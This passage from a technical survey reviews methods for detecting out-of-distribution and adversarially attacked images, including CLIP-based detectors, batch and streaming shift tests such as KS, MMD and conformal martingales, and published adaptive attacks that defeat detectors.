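The third step uses only clean images, so it doesn't guarantee that attacks will move images along $v$. Attacks did so in the tests, but a simple average over the sentences worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 91.0% compared with 92.5% using $v$. A4D needs one pass through CLIP and took about 9 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

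Krakover and colleagues attacked four classifiers on TinyImageNet. Five of the seven attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They included AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and Square, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The figures are AUROC for A4D:

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
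| FGSM | 99.6% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 83.2% |
| AutoAttack | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Square | 93.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepFool | 77.6% | 85.6% | 78.6% | 63.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.0% | 86.3% | 77.3% | 62.8% |

On three of the classifiers, A4D had a higher average than a Mahalanobis detector tuned separately for each attack. But on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 88.9% and A4D averaged 85.0%.

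DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were the hardest attacks to detect. Krakover and colleagues point out that these two mainly change edges already present in the image, while the others look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. Both also search for small changes, which may make them harder to detect. If A4D works by detecting noise, it will probably also flag harmless grainy photographs.

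A4D is "zero-shot" in that it trains no network on attacked images, but its design did rely on them. Its sentences were chosen by hand, based on how well each one worked on a validation set that included attacked images. The wording made a large difference. "A noisy image", for example, barely separated clean images from attacked ones. The final method's validation results are identical to the DeiT-Small results in the table, so the design and the test may have used the same images for that classifier.

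All seven attacks targeted only the classifier, and the main experiments include no attacker who knew about A4D. Such an attacker could also target CLIP, whose weights are public and which is easy to fool. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) calls it "highly vulnerable" to adversarial changes, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still treats this vulnerability as an open problem.

### New to whom?

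An image can be unlike anything in the classifier's training data but similar to images in the detector's. A dog-breed classifier may have been trained without any pictures of teapots, but CLIP's 400 million training images very likely include many. Ming and colleagues define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the task's classes, regardless of CLIP's training data. That definition is consistent, but it changes the test from detecting unfamiliar images to recognising images outside the task's classes.

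NegLabel flags a teapot because the picture matches "teapot", or some other word on its list, better than any breed of dog. An operator has good reason to use CLIP's knowledge of such objects, but an FPR95 of 1.9% on photographs of species is weak evidence that the detector would notice an object that is new to CLIP as well as to the classifier, such as a newly designed device or a rare finding on a medical scan. CLIP's pretraining also makes comparisons with older detectors uneven, since those used only the classifier's training images.

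Researchers can reduce the problem by checking for overlap. Keser and colleagues chose foundation models whose training data, according to their checks, did not include the test images. Krakover and colleagues added a dataset of road surfaces published after CLIP. Even with these precautions, a foundation model may have been trained on other images of the same kinds of object. The problem affects density models less because they compare an image with the classifier's own training images. If Cityscapes contains no foggy streets, for example, an image of one still falls in a region of low density, even if the foundation model was trained on thousands of them.

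### The price of independence

A detector that uses a separate model can protect several classifiers, including commercial ones whose features nobody outside the company can read, and it keeps working when the classifier changes. MCM can also switch to a new task when given a new list of class names. The drawback is having to run another large network, unless CLIP is already the classifier.

A disadvantage is that the detector doesn't use the classifier's answer, so it gives an image the same score however accurate the classifier is. If an attack fails and the classifier still labels a picture of a dog "dog", A4D may flag the image just as it would for a successful attack.

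The score can still indicate which images are hard for classifiers in general. Keser and colleagues tested three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on street scenes from India. When they kept only the quarter of the images that their monitor scored as most like Cityscapes, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, rose from 43.6% to 49.4% for the first network, from 45.9% to 50.5% for the second, and from 34.2% to 38.4% for the third.

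These are modest gains for discarding three quarters of the images. In the combined-shift test from an earlier version of Keser and colleagues' paper, the same monitor had an FPR95 of 0% on the Indian scenes. At that threshold it would have flagged nearly all of them, including those the networks handled well.

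## Tests on batches and streams of images

A detector that scores images one at a time can miss a shift that is obvious in a batch of 100. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the classifier's confidence drops by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width before and after the change, then confidence on a single image separates old images from new ones with an AUROC of 58%. The average confidence of 100 images varies a tenth as much as that of one image, so the same drop amounts to three standard deviations of the batch average, and the AUROC rises to 98%.

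Some shifts leave every individual image normal. If a tenth of the images usually show cats, a batch of 100 without any cats should occur by chance only once in about 38,000 batches, yet each image in it may be ordinary. The drawback of testing a batch is that an alarm doesn't identify the abnormal images and comes only after enough of them have arrived.

### Comparing a batch with held-out images

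Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of testing a batch. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Reduce each image to a few numbers, because statistical tests work badly on thousands of pixel values.
2. Compare the numbers from the new batch with those from held-out normal images. This takes a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.
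3. If there are several tests, correct for the extra chances of a false alarm.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let $F_p(z)$ be the share of held-out images with a value of at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ the same share in the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 on five held-out images, and 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.97 on five new ones. At $z = 0.60$, three of the five new images lie at or below $z$ and none of the held-out ones do, so $Z = 0.6$. With groups this small, chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.6 in 36% of cases, so the p-value is 0.36, which is far too high for an alarm. With 50 images in each group, the same gap would have a p-value of roughly one in a hundred million.

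If each image is represented by ten numbers, the detector runs ten KS tests. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the allowed rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $K$, and the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, here 0.5%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It measures the similarity of two images with the same kind of function as the kernel density, $\kappa(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma}$. If $x$ and $x'$ are two random normal images and $y$ and $y'$ two random images from the new source, then

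$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,y).$$

When both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. To get a p-value, the test shuffles the images between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. MMD can detect a change in how the numbers vary together, which separate KS tests miss. But MMD compares every pair of images, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new ones.

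The shifts applied to MNIST and CIFAR-10 included noise, rotation, FGSM attacks and the removal of images from one class. They were usually applied at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows the share of shifts detected, with an allowed false alarm rate of 5%. The untrained autoencoder compresses images using random weights. The domain classifier is a network that learns to tell new images from old ones, and the test checks whether it does better than guessing.

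| Numbers for each image | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class only | chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
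| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |

KS tests on the classifier's own softmax outputs were the best choice overall, and the operator already has these outputs. When only the class proportions change, earlier work by Lipton and colleagues gives a theoretical reason for using them. For other shifts, the evidence is only experimental. Part of the advantage may come from the small number of tests, because ten outputs need a much milder correction for multiple testing than thousands of pixels.

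The averages combine easy and hard shifts. With 100 images, the test on softmax outputs detected 70% of the strongest rotations, displacements and zooms, but only 3% of the weakest noise. With 10,000 images, it still detected only 10% of that noise. With 100 images, it detected 64% of shifts that affected the whole batch, but 25% of those that affected a tenth of it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single images may be better suited to batches in which few images are altered.

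### Distances to the class averages

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, kept the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction but replaced the softmax outputs. They multiply each feature that enters a chosen layer by each of its weights in that layer, which gives a matrix of products for every image. They then measure the distance between the image's matrix and the average matrix for each class. For class $c$, this works out as

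$$\text{MAGDiff}_c(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \|w_i\|^2\,\big(h_i(x) - \mu_{c,i}\big)^2},$$

where $w_i$ contains the weights that multiply feature $h_i$, and $\mu_{c,i}$ is the feature's average over training images of the class. MAGDiff is therefore a distance in feature space that counts a feature more heavily if the layer gives it large weights. Each image gets one number per class, so the number of tests is the same as for the softmax outputs.

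Arnal and colleagues measured the power of the tests, meaning the probability that they detect a real shift. In the CIFAR-10 experiments below, half of the images had a mild alteration, the second of six levels:

| Alteration | Softmax, 100 images | MAGDiff, 100 images | Softmax, 500 images | MAGDiff, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 19.1% | 47.0% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Blur | 6.8% | 18.9% | 30.4% | 93.2% |
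| Rotation, displacement, zoom and shear | 4.4% | 6.7% | 16.5% | 60.1% |

With 10 images, both methods stayed below 3% in all three rows, so MAGDiff reduces the number of images needed but doesn't work on very small batches. It also didn't improve detection when only the class proportions changed. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because the softmax outputs already summarise the network's information about the classes.

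### A window of recent images

KS tests become slow when the set of normal images is large. The coverage-based detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues built for monitoring streams needs only ten thresholds and ten bounds. It starts from the idea of a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of images it answers is its coverage. The detector works in four steps:

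1. It measures confidence as one minus the entropy of the softmax output, and sets ten thresholds for coverages spread between 10% and just under 100%.
2. For each threshold, it uses a sample of normal images to calculate a lower bound $b_j$, which the true coverage should exceed with 99% confidence.
3. It measures the coverage $\hat c_j$ in a window of new images and averages the shortfalls:

$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(0,\; b_j - \hat c_j)$$

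4. It uses a t-test, a standard test for averages, to decide whether $V$ is significantly above zero.

If half of 49,000 normal images exceed a threshold, the lower bound is about 49%. If only 35 of 100 new images exceed it, the shortfall is 14 percentage points. The t-test treats the ten checks of each image as separate observations, although they are closely related, so the actual false alarm rate may differ from the nominal rate.

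Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet with noise, rotation, zoom, very small attacks, and photographs that are OOD or naturally hard to classify. The AUROC figures below, for ResNet-50, measure how well each method separates shifted windows from normal ones. The last column gives the figures for a t-test on the average entropy of single images.

| Images in the window | Coverage bounds | KS on softmax outputs | MMD on features | Average entropy |
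|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 75% | 64% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 87% | 74% |
| 100 | 93% | 89% | 83% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 90% |

The coverage bounds and the average entropy use the same confidence score, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave the detector 1,000 out-of-distribution photographs, coverage was normal at the 90% threshold and fell furthest short near 40%. The photographs produced fewer very confident predictions than normal and about the normal number of very uncertain ones.

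Shifts remain hard to detect in small windows. With ten images, the coverage bounds had an FPR95 (here the share of shifted windows that pass) of 84%, compared with 67% for KS tests on the softmax outputs, even though the coverage bounds had the higher AUROC. Their clearest advantage is speed. With a simulated set of a million normal images, they checked a window in about half a millisecond, while the KS tests took 97 seconds.

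Lower bounds on coverage detect a loss of confidence. They would miss an attack that makes the classifier more confident, because such an attack raises coverage. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe upper bounds, which could detect this increase.

### Images that arrive one by one

A monitor that runs a new test on every window will eventually raise a false alarm. At 5% per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent windows is over 99%. A conformal martingale instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

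The method ranks each new image's score among all the scores so far. Its conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as high as its own. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Unusually high scores produce small p-values. The detector then bets on small p-values, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it after each image by a factor whose average is 1 if there is no shift. One possible factor, from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is

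$$f(p) = \frac{1-\lambda p}{1-\lambda/2}, \qquad M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(p_i).$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.6, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an $\alpha$ of 5%. Seven p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 26.8, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

The guarantee follows from the fairness of the bets. Without a shift, the expected capital never exceeds 1. If more than 5% of gamblers could reach 20 and stop there, their capital alone would bring the average above 1. Formally,

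$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t M_t \ge 1/\alpha\Big) \le \alpha.$$

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes a betting test for a ResNet-50 that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100. The capital passed 100 on slightly brightened ImageNet photographs and stayed below 1 on unaltered ones.

Ranking each image among all earlier ones makes a shift harder to catch the longer it goes undetected, because the shifted images join the comparison group. If a shift comes after 1,000 normal images and every shifted image scores higher than every normal one, the first shifted image gets a p-value of about 0.001. After 1,000 shifted images, half of the group is shifted, and the p-values for new shifted images spread between 0 and 0.5.

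In 2026, Shaer and colleagues addressed this by comparing every image with a fixed set of normal images. But a finite sample never matches the true distribution exactly, and over a long run a gambler could profit from the small mismatch and raise a false alarm. Their method therefore charges a fee for every bet, proportional to the bet's size and the uncertainty about the distribution. With 1,000 normal images and 95% confidence, this uncertainty is 4.3 percentage points by a standard formula. The new images' average rank must then move from 50% to below 45.7% or above 54.3% before the gambler can expect to profit, so the method misses weaker shifts.

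The fees also use up capital while there is no shift. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divided the starting capital among many gamblers who begin at different times and hold cash until then. Later starters get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough that the gambler who begins after 8,000 images still has about a millionth of the total. If capital then grows by 30% per image, this gambler needs about 64 images to reach 20, compared with 12 for one who starts with the full amount. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time, and Liu and colleagues proved that no detector with the same guarantee can avoid growth of this order.

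They tested the method on ImageNet photographs with strong noise, blur and other corruptions, using the entropy of a vision transformer's predictions as the score. With 1,000 normal images for comparison, and corruption starting after 8,000 clean images, the method took a median of 51 images to detect the corruption, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. The result depends on the score, since no betting strategy can detect a shift that leaves the entropies unchanged.

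*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the normal images fixed, but accounts for the mismatch by using the earlier scores to calculate where the next one should fall. Nine normal scores divide the scale into ten gaps. If four of the first ten new scores have landed in the top gap, the chance that the next one lands there is $(4+1)/(10+10) = 25\%$, even without a shift. Bets at these odds are fair, so a small mismatch no longer gives the gambler an advantage.

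*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) builds its martingale on a learned classifier and reports that this detects shifts faster than conformal martingales do. *WATCH* (2025) weights the earlier data when it computes p-values, so the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs and still raise an alarm for severe ones.

With labels, a monitor can also look for concept shift, a change in how images relate to their labels, such as when a clinic changes its definition of a disease. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) ranks each example only among those with the same label, which separates concept shift from a change in the proportions of the labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses martingales for training instead of monitoring. It trains a network to compute features in which the detector finds no shift, aiming to make the network work on new distributions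 as well.

### Shifts that harm accuracy

With enough images, a test can detect differences that have little or no effect on a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are usually assumed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly more to the right, but this didn't hurt the classifier's accuracy. On photographs of objects taken from all sides, the tests correctly detected that the new images showed the objects from different angles, but the classifier was just as accurate on them. MAGDiff also reliably detected blur that barely reduced accuracy on MNIST.

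Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a change in class proportions that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of 50 conformal martingales detected it, even when the monitor had processed some normal data first.

Their own method monitors the classifier's errors instead of its inputs. It calculates a lower limit for the error rate in use, valid at every point in time, and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the original error rate is at most 12% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm comes once the lower limit exceeds 17%. A harmless change of camera wouldn't trigger it. But the method needs correct labels for at least some of the new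 images, and these labels often arrive late or not at all.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer labels. They take the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, have somebody label them, and check the original classifier's accuracy on those. In their experiments, the method distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only one image in every 100 to 1,000. Because the method selects the most unusual images, it may exaggerate the harm when only a few images have changed.

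### Attacked batches and repeated queries

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues, who added an extra class to the classifier to detect single adversarial inputs, also used MMD to compare groups of attacked inputs with normal ones. They reported that 10 to 100 inputs were enough to detect an attack confidently. Rabanser and colleagues got weaker results for FGSM attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. MMD with the untrained autoencoder detected 27% of attacked batches of 100 images and 40% of batches of 1,000, while KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 43% and 83%. These averages include batches in which only a tenth of the images were attacked.

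An attacker may need only one successful image, and one altered image among a thousand normal ones hardly changes the batch's statistics. Very different images can also produce the same softmax outputs, so Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their tests as a defence against attackers.

For attackers who can't see the classifier's weights, the search for an adversarial example can itself leave a pattern. An attack such as Square submits an image, observes the output, changes the image slightly and tries again, often thousands of times. Ordinary users seldom send so many near-copies of one picture. Stateful detection, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2019, keeps a record of each user's recent queries and looks for such a series:

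1. A network like CADet's turns each query into a short code, which is similar for slightly altered copies of the same image.
2. The detector measures the average distance from the new code to its nearest neighbours among the user's earlier codes.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the user, and the operator can close the account.

An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so Blacklight, from 2022, compares queries from all users. It needs no trained network. It rounds the pixel values, so that small changes often disappear, and cuts the image into overlapping segments. It then converts each segment into a hash, a short string that practically always differs between different segments, and keeps a small selection of these as the image's fingerprint. Two queries that share enough hashes are probably near-copies. Looking up a hash is fast even among millions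 of stored ones, so the detector can check each query as it arrives. In the paper's experiments, it usually caught attacks after only a handful of queries.

Both detectors may raise false alarms when users submit consecutive video frames. They also can't detect an attacker who computes an adversarial example on a substitute classifier and submits it only once. Later attacks weakened the batch tests by matching the distribution of normal images more closely, and the query detectors by making successive queries less similar.

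## Detection when the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks whose designers ignored the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is finished and limited only by agreed rules such as the perturbation budget. If the defence then changes, it has to be tested against a new attack, much as a classifier tuned on its test images needs new test images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that, despite a great deal of work, few defences of any kind had withstood such attacks.

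### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack against ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Six did much worse than their builders had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The builders had often tested only against weak attacks. The network that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with false alarms on 28% of normal images. The kernel density detector expects attacked images to have lower density than normal ones, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. The MMD test that Grosse and colleagues had used on batches showed no significant difference with 100 attacked images, and on CIFAR-10 it showed none even with 10,000.

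Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. It used the fact that attacked digits differed from normal ones in their least important principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always black until an attack leaves faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

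Attackers with perfect knowledge searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and they evaded all ten detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows results for four detectors on MNIST. The last column gives the average $L_2$ size of the change an informed attacker needed. Without a detector, this average was 2.05.

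| Detector | Uninformed attacks caught | Change needed by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate binary classifier | 98% | 2.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75% | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | not given | 3.81 |

The two detectors that caught nearly every uninformed attack forced an informed attacker to change the image only about 10% more. Dropout caught fewer of the uninformed attacks but forced much larger changes, because the attacker needed an image that fooled many random versions of the network. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

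The first adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A second attack, with a reformulated goal, got 98% of the images past it. If the detector's builders had run only the first attack, they could have reported that their detector withstood an adaptive attack.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

This happened repeatedly over the next few years. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and got past all of them with existing techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or used one with a complicated goal that had little to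 do with evading the new defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits move back towards another class. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the test detects standard attacks because they produce images that are either unusually close to a class boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. An attacker can aim for an image that is ordinary in both respects. The original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on one CIFAR-10 network for changes of up to 8 brightness steps. An attack that imitated the logits of a normal image cut this to 17%, and a version that also allowed for the noise cut it to zero, while fooling the classifier every time. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really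 Odd?* (2019).

A second detector also checked whether the classifier's output was stable under noise, and it measured how many steps an attack would need to change the answer. It was first tested against an attack that optimized for four goals at once. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

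The best result came from a defence by Yin and colleagues that trains one detector per class on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to withstand their attack. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack lowered one version's accuracy from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%. Further attempts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely to exist. But even 37% is lower than the accuracy of a classifier trained on attacked images in the ordinary way, without a detector.

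### Attacks that match a whole distribution

An attack that copies the features of one normal image may fool a detector that checks single images but still be detectable in a batch. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) found that tests on most layers of a network caught more than 60% of batches of 100 such images. The paper's own attack alters many images together so that their features, as a group, follow the distribution of normal images' features.

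To evade detection, an attack has to match the features of clean images in every layer. When the attack matched only the features before the last layer, a recent MMD-based test on those features caught 1% of batches of 100 images, but tests on most earlier layers still caught 80% to 100%. When it matched all layers, no layer's test caught more than 3% of batches, and 97% of the images still fooled a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

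The same attack worked without adjustment against four detectors for single images. The figures are FPR95, here the share of normal images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the attacks. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%.

| Detector | Standard PGD attack | Distribution-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender (Gaussian mixtures fitted to features) | 34% | 92% |
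| Log-odds test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA (nearest neighbours in all layers) | 83% | 90% |

JTLA had little to lose, since it was already close to guessing on the PGD images. It did much better against another standard attack.

The MMD-based test caught 78% of batches from the distribution-matching attack when it had 1,000 attacked images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, but operators will rarely have that many. The attack was less effective against a classifier trained to resist attacks. Only 42% of the images fooled that classifier, and the test caught 37% of batches of 300.

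### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

All these results concern particular detectors, so they don't rule out a better one. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a theorem that applies to every detector for single images.

Treat the classifier and its detector as one system $D$, which either names a class or rejects the image. $D$ is robust on an image $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or still names the right class. From $D$, Tramèr builds a classifier $C$ that never rejects:

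1. Run $D$ on the image received, $\hat x$. If $D$ names a class, return it.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $D$ accepts, and return the class that $D$ gives it.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If $D$ accepts $\hat x$, its answer is right, because $\hat x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $D$ rejects it, the search is bound to find something, since $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but

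$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

and within that distance $D$ never accepts an image under a wrong class. So $C$ answers correctly. A detector that is robust within $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$, on at least as many images.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

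### What the theorem says about published results

Researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years and know roughly how good the best ones are. Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. If a detector's false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors add up to 44%, as they do for JTLA on CIFAR-10, then the system handles at least 56% of images correctly. By the theorem, a classifier exists that does the same at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, this classifier would be far better than any that researchers had built. The table shows five of the 14:

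| Detector and dataset | Claimed budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20 brightness steps | 81% | 59% |
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | 4 brightness steps | 96% | 85% |
| JTLA, CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | $L_2$ of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds test, CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps | 66% | 79% |

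It is much more likely that the tests of these detectors missed stronger attacks than that the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. JTLA's evaluation did use an adaptive attack, but on MNIST it allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could simply turn one digit into another.

Tramèr treats a detector's results against fixed attacks as estimates of its worst-case performance. A paper that claims only to detect FGSM images makes no worst-case claim, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem, however high its detection rate. Passing Tramèr's check also proves little about a detector's robustness. The log-odds test was one of the two detectors whose figures looked plausible, yet an attack designed with knowledge of the test reduced its detection rate to zero.

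A practical robust detector could still exist without a practical robust classifier, because the search in step 2 may be too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and no efficient method is sure to find an accepted image nearby if $D$ is a neural network. Tramèr admits this possibility, but argues that computation doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they can learn to classify all their training images correctly under attack and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they need more data, and the construction uses no additional data. His argument is a good reason to distrust a spectacular detection result, though it doesn't refute one.

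The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust within $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different answer for any other image within $\epsilon/2$. The option to reject can therefore double the perturbation budget that a system withstands. However, the detector may perform worse on normal images, because it also rejects those that lie too close to a class boundary.

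Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, fit this factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison guaranteed 39% accuracy against changes of 4 brightness steps, and a certified detector guaranteed 37% against 8 steps. When both budgets were doubled, to 8 steps for the classifier and 16 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. The converse would turn the first classifier into a detector that withstands 8 steps on 39% of images, but that detector might reject or misclassify up to 61% of unaltered images.

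The proof requires a measure of distance between images that satisfies the inequality used above. The usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy it, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto a picture.

### Unfamiliar images made to look familiar

An attacker can also start with an OOD image and alter it so that the detector accepts it. An OOD image has no correct class, so training the classifier to keep its answers stable under attack doesn't solve the problem. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to this threat robust OOD detection. It requires the detector's decision to stay the same for every change within the perturbation budget, whether the original image is normal or abnormal.

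Ordinary OOD detectors fail badly when the attacker knows about them. Kaya and colleagues tested their attack on the ReAct detector, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and images of house numbers as the OOD data. When set to accept 95% of normal images, ReAct originally let through 19% of the house numbers. After the attack changed each pixel value by less than 3 brightness steps, ReAct let through 95% of them, the same rate as for normal images and so no better than guessing.

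Tests for dataset shift also failed under attack. One test always distinguished photographs of Boeing 747s from photographs of Boeing 737s with 100 images of each, and another always detected artificial snow. After the attack, neither test detected the shift even with 300 images. Natural shifts such as snow involve no attacker, so this failure matters mainly where someone gains from hiding a shift.

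Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about auxiliary images, but an attacker can look for a nearby version about which it is confident. The obvious reply is to train on that version:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell_{\text{out}}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is large when the network is confident. At every training step, an attack such as PGD looks for the change that makes the outlier $x'$ look most familiar, and the network then learns to be less confident about the result. Three methods build on this idea:

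- ACET, from Hein and colleagues' paper on ReLU networks, uses random noise images as outliers and penalises the highest class probability.
- ALOE, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks the normal training images as well as the outliers. They reported that it raised the AUROC under attack by 58 points on CIFAR-10 and 47 on CIFAR-100.
- ATOM, from the same group, goes through a large auxiliary collection and picks outliers that the current network finds hard to tell from normal images. It reduced the FPR95 on attacked outliers by up to 58 points on CIFAR-10.

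These figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later showed that better attacks could break two published defences of OOD detectors, much as had happened with attack detectors.

### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate avoids this problem by bounding the confidence over all possible changes at once. The simplest way is to compute, for every unit in the network, the lowest and highest value it could take. Consider a unit that calculates $z = w^\top x + b$. If every input can change by up to $\epsilon$, then

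$$w^\top x + b - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; z \;\le\; w^\top x + b + \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

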